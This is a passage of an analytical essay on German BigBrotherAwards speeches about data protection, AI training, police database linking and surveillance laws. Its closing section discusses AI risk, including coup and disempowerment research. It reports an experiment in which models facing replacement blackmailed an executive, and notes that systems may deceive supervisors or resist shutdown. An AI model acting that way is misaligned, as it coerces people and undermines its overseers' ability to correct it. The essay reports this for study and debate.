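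Five years after the Alexa speech, padeluun gave a laudatio for the videoconferencing service Zoom. *Zoom Video Communications, Inc* (padeluun, 2023) focuses on access by American and Chinese authorities and on the group pressure to join calls. He refuses to use Zoom even when this means losing a fee. He does not discuss AI, but he quotes Zoom's privacy statement, which lists content that users upload or create among the data Zoom collects. A few months later, users noticed that Zoom's new terms appeared to permit AI training on such content. After protests, Zoom promised not to use customers' audio, video or chats for this purpose. The episode illustrates that stored data can be put to a new use and that customers can sometimes stop it.

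In 2025, his fellow juror Frank Rosengart of the Chaos Computer Club applied the argument to generative AI in *Google*, his award speech for Google's assistant Gemini. He criticises Google for replacing the old assistant on Android phones through automatic updates. Gemini can read messages and draft replies, and it does most of the processing on Google's servers. Google uses conversations to train its models, lets human reviewers read some of them and may store these records for up to three years. Rosengart compares this with the Alexa award.

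The comparison is fair for storage and human review, and chat partners are in the same position as padeluun's ravioli-ordering visitor, because their messages may reach Google without their consent. But training adds another risk, because a language model learns to predict the next word from enormous amounts of text and can occasionally reproduce a passage it was trained on. Rosengart calls it improbable that a stranger's answer will contain parts of his conversations, but says it can't be ruled out and that attackers have already extracted such fragments from models. In 2020, researchers retrieved names and telephone numbers from an early OpenAI model. Deleting a file afterwards does not remove what a model has learned from it. Google says it recognises sensitive data and excludes it from training.

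Users can object to training, though Rosengart complains that they have to navigate several menus, and even then Google keeps conversations for 72 hours. He advises deactivating Gemini.

### The Digital Omnibus and training data

In September 2026 the jury turned from companies to legislation and gave an award to the European Commission's Digital Omnibus. The speaker was most likely Ralf Bendrath, whom BigBrotherAwards (2026) lists as a guest speaker. Bendrath advises the Greens in the European Parliament, worked for the Parliament's lead negotiator on the GDPR, and had already presented a talk against the package, Lohninger and Bendrath's *Throwing your rights under the Omnibus*. According to anubis's (2026) summary, *Résultats des Big Brother Awards Allemagne 2026*, one reason for the award was that companies could train AI on personal data without consent.

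The dispute is about "legitimate interest", one of the grounds on which the GDPR allows the use of personal data. A company that relies on it needs no consent, but it must need the data for a lawful aim, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh that aim. AI developers already rely on this ground, though lawyers disagree about whether they may. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the proposed Article 88bis would write it into the GDPR for developing and operating AI.

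Supporters of the clause want legal certainty. Germany pushed for it because it might help European AI companies, according to *Datenschützer warnen vor Pauschalerlaubnis für KI-Training* (Dachwitz, 2026). Training a model requires large amounts of text, and a developer can hardly ask everyone named on a web page for consent. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, has also accepted that training without consent can be lawful.

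The Vienna-based privacy group noyb calls the clause "digital expropriation". Its *AI* (2026) argues that companies' interests would automatically prevail, even over those of people who were never their customers and wrote something in a chat decades ago. The group expects the largest American companies to gain most, since they hold the most data. Its chairman, Max Schrems, finds it absurd to privilege a high-risk technology over ordinary software. Dachwitz reports noyb's further objection that the clause covers any AI, whatever its purpose. The legal scholar Paulina Jo Pesch argues that interests cannot be weighed fairly if nobody can tell what happens to the data inside a model or where it will reappear.

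If courts still weigh the interests in each case, Article 88bis mostly confirms current practice. But if they read it as settling the matter in advance, noyb is right, and people are left with a right to object that they can use only if they know who has their data.

Data minimisation is also harder to apply to a general-purpose model than to a speaker. It is easy to see that a speaker doesn't need to store a recording to set a timer, but a general-purpose model has such a broad purpose that almost any text helps to train it. The rule can still require developers to leave out private messages or remove names and account numbers, which takes effort and may reduce the model's quality. But the rule will not limit much unless the law also limits the purpose.

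The EU's member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They kept the clause, which an earlier draft under Cyprus's presidency had deleted. However, White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they rejected the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data, which the award had also attacked, so the GDPR's definition would stay. Germany supported the AI clause but voted against the position as a whole, as did Austria and Estonia, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

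None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the member states and the Commission. In early October its political camps still disagreed widely, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*.

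## Police databases, state surveillance and the debate on AI risk

On 25 September 2026, padeluun performed a slam poem called "The Total Account" at the awards ceremony in Bielefeld. BigBrotherAwards wrote in its description that anyone who considers only individual cameras, laws or databases might miss "what really matters", because together these form an infrastructure of control.

padeluun had already listed surveillance measures side by side in his 2007 essay. The poem makes a more demanding claim, since the parts of an infrastructure have to work together. A camera records a number plate, a register gives the owner's name, and a telephone company's records show whom the owner rang that evening. Each source reveals little by itself. Whether the claim is right therefore depends on how far the authorities can join their data, and two countries with the same number of cameras may differ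 greatly in this.

The poem also points to a weakness in how parliaments work. Members vote on one bill at a time, never on the total, and each new power looks modest next to those that already exist. In 2026, the federal government approved its third attempt at data retention, which would require internet providers to store the IP addresses of all their users. Frankfurt's police use software to analyse the faces of people who walk through the red-light district. Lower Saxony's draft police law covers software that links databases, cameras that detect suspicious behaviour, and live facial recognition.

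### The overall surveillance account

German lawyers call this kind of reckoning the overall surveillance account (Überwachungsgesamtrechnung). The organisers' description of the poem does not mention the term, although the poem's title comes close to it.

The idea goes back to March 2010, when the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that made telecommunications companies store everyone's connection data for six months. The court held that such storage could be constitutional, but that the state must never record everything citizens do in exercising their freedom. It counted this limit as part of Germany's constitutional identity. A parliament that introduces one such data collection must therefore show more restraint about the next.

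The legal scholar Alexander Roßnagel, who later became Hesse's data protection commissioner, coined the term that year and derived a two-step procedure from the ruling. Parliament would first ask whether a new surveillance measure is proportionate in itself, and then whether the combined burden of all surveillance measures would still be proportionate with it. If a measure passed the first test but failed the second, parliament would have to drop it or give up an older one.

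Jörg Pohle, who studies the history and theory of data protection, objects that the term promises more than it can deliver. He would rather take stock of the freedom that people still have. The difficulty is clear in the most developed attempt at a calculation, which Poscher (2026) discusses in the lecture *A Barometer for Government Surveillance*. Ralf Poscher and his colleagues at the Max Planck Institute in Freiburg proposed an index that counts how often authorities use each power in a year and weights each use by how seriously it interferes with people's rights.

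Suppose the authorities query 10,000 bank accounts, with a weight of 1, and bug 100 homes, with a weight of 100. Each power then adds 10,000 to the index. If bugging a home had a weight of 50 instead, it would add only 5,000, and no measurement can settle which weight is right. The index is still useful for comparing years if the weights stay the same.

A simple sum also leaves out the links between databases, which are the point of padeluun's poem. Ten databases make 45 possible pairs, and it matters a great deal which databases the police can search together. A list of these links and the legal barriers between the databases would be less impressive than a single number but more useful to a parliament, because members could see which connection to forbid.

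### How police software links databases

Police forces keep case files, lists of wanted people, intercepted calls and the contents of seized phones in separate systems. An officer who wants all the information on a number plate has to search each system. Automated data analysis removes this step by connecting the systems. The software sorts their contents into objects such as people, vehicles, telephone numbers and addresses. It then determines which entries refer to the same object, for instance whether "J. Meier" and "Jens Meyer" are one man, and links objects that appear in the same file. The officer can follow these links from one object to the next or search for a pattern, such as everyone connected to two crime scenes.

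In an invented example, police are looking for a gang that blows up cash machines. Clara is not involved, but her name and address are in the case files because she reported a burglary three years ago. A suspect's cousin used to live in her flat, so the program shows her two steps away from the suspect. Every link is correct, but together they don't implicate her. A careful officer will see this immediately, but a careless one may start to watch her, and she will probably never find out why.

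padeluun's fellow jurors gave the award speeches on this software. Hesse was the first German state to buy it from the American company Palantir, and its interior minister, Peter Beuth, received an award for this in 2019. Gössner (2019), in *Peter Beuth*, objected to the purchase from a company close to the CIA, to the access Palantir gained to police networks, and to the automatic linking of mass data from police and outside sources. The first two objections concern the supplier. The third would apply equally to a program that the Hessian police had written themselves.

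The Constitutional Court addressed the third in its February 2023 ruling on the police laws of Hesse and Hamburg. It found that linking stored data interferes with informational self-determination separately from the original collection, because the police can learn things about a person that no single file contains. The seriousness of the interference depends on the type and amount of data and on the method. A search that starts with a known suspect and covers a few files is less serious than an open search through all the data, and self-learning software can make the interference more serious.

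If a law allows serious interference of this kind, the police may use the software only to protect especially important interests, such as life, liberty or the security of the state, and only when facts point to a sufficiently specific danger. Parliament can permit analysis under weaker conditions if it narrows the data and methods enough. Hesse's law neither set these strict conditions nor sufficiently narrowed the data and methods. The court gave the state until the end of September 2023 to replace it, while Hamburg's rule became void immediately.

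The ruling therefore supports the poem's central claim in one important respect, because the court treated combining databases as a separate burden. But the court did not require the police to keep their databases apart, and a legislature can comply with the ruling by writing a precise law.

### Linking records and predicting crimes

Predictive policing, which uses data to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them, is a different activity, although the same software may support both activities.

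Several German states tried the first kind against burglary in the 2010s. Burglars often return to the same neighbourhood within days, so the programs marked the area around a recent break-in for extra patrols. This required data on places and times but hardly any on individuals. Niekrenz (2025) says in *Federal Minister of the Interior Alexander Dobrindt* that the states quickly abandoned the programs because they had no measurable success. An evaluation in Baden-Württemberg had found that any effect was probably moderate and hard to separate from ordinary fluctuations in burglary.

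Forecasts about people are far more dangerous, partly because they can be wrong about most of the people they flag. Suppose a database covers a million people, 100 of whom will commit a certain serious crime next year. A very good program flags 90 of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, or 9,999 people. Fewer than one in a hundred of the people it flags will therefore commit the crime. That share is even smaller for rarer crimes.

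Niekrenz's own objection is that such calculations will most often cast suspicion on people who are poor, have dark skin or have a first name that does not sound German. She points to French and Dutch systems for detecting welfare fraud that wrongly targeted single parents and disabled people. Such discrimination can arise from uneven policing. If officers check one district twice as often as another, they will record more offences there even if residents of both break the law equally often. A program that learns from these records will recommend still more checks in the first district.

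Her speech is less convincing where it blurs the two activities. She calls Palantir's Gotham a mixture of Chinese social scoring and the film *Minority Report*, in which the police arrest murderers before they kill, but searching files for links between a suspect and a telephone number neither predicts crimes nor scores citizens. She is more precise in a note, which says that AI components can be connected to Gotham. She also finds it telling that the draft law would allow analysis to prevent crimes. But prevention has long been part of German police work, and the 2023 ruling permits analysis for that purpose if there is a sufficiently specific danger.

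Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited systems that assess the risk of someone committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. It permits systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. An authority whose officers confirm every result might try to rely on this exception, so it matters whether they really examine each case.

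### The federal bills and the government's case

In October 2025, Niekrenz gave the award speech for Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt, who was, by Borchers's count, the 14th interior minister to receive a German award. Dobrindt's draft laws would have let the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) search its databases with such software. She criticised the list of offences, which ran from murder and terrorism to betting fraud and receiving stolen goods, and said that the court had forbidden using witnesses' data at all. Her criticism of the list is strong, because betting fraud does not threaten anyone's life, but her claim about witnesses goes too far. The court treated the inclusion of witnesses and other uninvolved people as a serious additional burden, which is a reason for strict limits but not an absolute ban.

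The drafts also covered face search, in which an officer would upload a photograph of a suspect or witness and software would look for the same face in pictures on the internet. Niekrenz considers services that offer this, such as PimEyes and Clearview AI, illegal because they measure the faces of everybody whose picture is online. The AI Act prohibits building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, and the police probably could not search the whole internet for a face without such a database.

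In March 2026, Dobrindt and Justice Minister Stefanie Hubig agreed to extend the digital powers of the BKA and the federal police through three bills. *Staat scannt Verhalten* (Siegmund-Schultze, 2026) reports that the plans also include AI video surveillance. On 29 April, the cabinet approved bills under the heading of strengthening the police and prosecutors, according to *Überwachungspläne* (Aktion Freiheit statt Angst, 2026). Cabinet approval sends a bill to parliament but does not make it law.

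The government's first argument is that investigators have a large amount of data to search. In terrorism or organised crime cases, they may have to go through several seized phones and thousands of files while an attack is imminent, and people may die if they miss a connection. Supporters of face search cite Daniela Klette, a suspected member of the Red Army Faction who had been in hiding for decades. Journalists found pictures of her online with PimEyes some months before the police arrested her in February 2024. Supporters ask why the police should not be allowed to use a tool that any stalker can use.

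This is a good argument for giving the police some means of searching quickly, but a weaker one for such broad powers. Klette was wanted on an arrest warrant for serious crimes, so a law limited to such cases would have covered her. The Society for Civil Rights (GFF), which had brought the case against Hesse and Hamburg, wrote a 30-page analysis of the plans, and Digitalcourage, Amnesty International and the Chaos Computer Club also criticised them, according to Aktion Freiheit statt Angst's *Weg in den Überwachungsstaat* (2026).

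The choice of supplier may have changed since. In February 2026 the campaign group Campact called it a success that federal authorities would not get Palantir. If that decision lasts, Niekrenz's warning that the BKA would depend on an American company is much weaker. Clara's situation stays the same, because a European program would find the same link.

Dobrindt's second award, in 2026, concerned the tax ID, which every resident has. The interior ministry wants to turn it into a universal personal number, Scheibchen reports. A program could then link records without having to infer from the names whether "J. Meier" and "Jens Meyer" are the same man. According to anubis, the jury fears that this would let authorities match data well beyond what their services require.

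The plan predates Dobrindt's time in office. In 2021 parliament decided to use the tax ID in around 50 public registers so that people would not have to submit a birth certificate to one office after another. A common number also prevents mix-ups between people with the same name. The law provides for an online "data protection cockpit", where people can see which authorities have exchanged their data. If it works, citizens can monitor the offices that monitor them, which padeluun found missing in 2007, although seeing an exchange afterwards does not let them stop it.

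### Unequal power and the risks of AI

padeluun objects to the power that pricing software, Alexa and state surveillance have over people who can neither see nor effectively contest it. Some research on AI risk starts from a similar imbalance.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, examines how a few people could use advanced AI to seize a state. Even a dictator needs soldiers, police officers and civil servants, and these people can refuse orders. If AI systems take over their work, this check disappears. The researchers worry about systems openly loyal to one leader, about secret loyalties that someone builds into a system before others adopt it, and about a small group having sole access to the most capable models.

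AI makes surveillance less dependent on human labour. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time employees and still could not read everything it collected, which AI can do. A government that wanted to find its critics would no longer need tens of thousands of people willing to help. A database that is fairly harmless because nobody has time to read it can therefore become dangerous even if no data is added.

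Verfassungsblog's *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat* (2026) describes a double shift of power through systems such as Palantir's, from citizens to the state and from the democratic state to private firms. It calls for red lines and open systems that independent experts can check. In its issue on the 2025 awards, FIfF-Kommunikation (2025) likewise complained that state institutions were joining in with the platform monopolies by deregulating and by using search engines and analysis tools themselves.

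*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence over institutions without anyone staging a coup or intending harm. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need their taxes, work and consent, and companies need workers and customers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have fewer reasons to serve them. Each ministry or firm that delegates a task to AI may be acting sensibly, since its competitors are doing the same. padeluun's indifference to whether stupidity or malice is at work fits this account well. The paper goes further, however, and argues that those at the top may eventually lose their influence too.

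The concern that AI systems themselves could escape control rests on a different argument. Developers train a system by rewarding results, and it may learn to pursue something other than what they intended. A capable system might then deceive its supervisors or resist being switched off to reach its goal. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of an e-mail account at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model learned from the messages that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Many of the models tried to blackmail the executive, some in most runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, so the experiment shows that such behaviour is possible but not how often it would occur in ordinary use.

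All three concerns are about unaccountable power, but they differ over who would hold it: a small group of people, institutions that no longer need the public, or the AI system. A person can accept padeluun's argument without believing that an AI system would hold such power. Whether an AI system develops goals of its own is a technical question that cannot be settled with evidence about supermarkets or interior ministers.

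The computer scientist Rainer Rehak, who is active in FIfF, criticizes how people talk about AI in general. In *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2025), he argues that stories of utopia and doom both distract from present problems, and that words such as "autonomy" and "decision" obscure who chooses what a system is for. He wants society to treat AI as a tool that humans direct and have to govern. This is a useful corrective in police work, because if an officer says that "the software" flagged Clara, nobody has to explain who decided to include burglary victims in the search.

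The point about responsibility is weaker as a reply to the fear of losing control. The developers were responsible for the models in the blackmail experiment, but none of them had wanted a model that blackmails people. Courts can use responsibility to decide whom to hold liable, but engineers also need to know why a system does something nobody asked for and how to stop it.

The remedies partly overlap, because data minimisation can also limit what a misbehaving system is able to do. An assistant without access to the executive's private messages would have had nothing to use for blackmail. But the remedies also conflict in some areas. AI companies record and examine what their systems do in order to notice misuse or dangerous behaviour, and these records often contain what users have told the systems. Deleting the records quickly protects users but makes it harder to investigate an incident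 discovered months later. Licensing only a few developers would make inspection easier but give those developers more power. Publishing the most capable models would spread that power, but anyone could then remove the models' safeguards.
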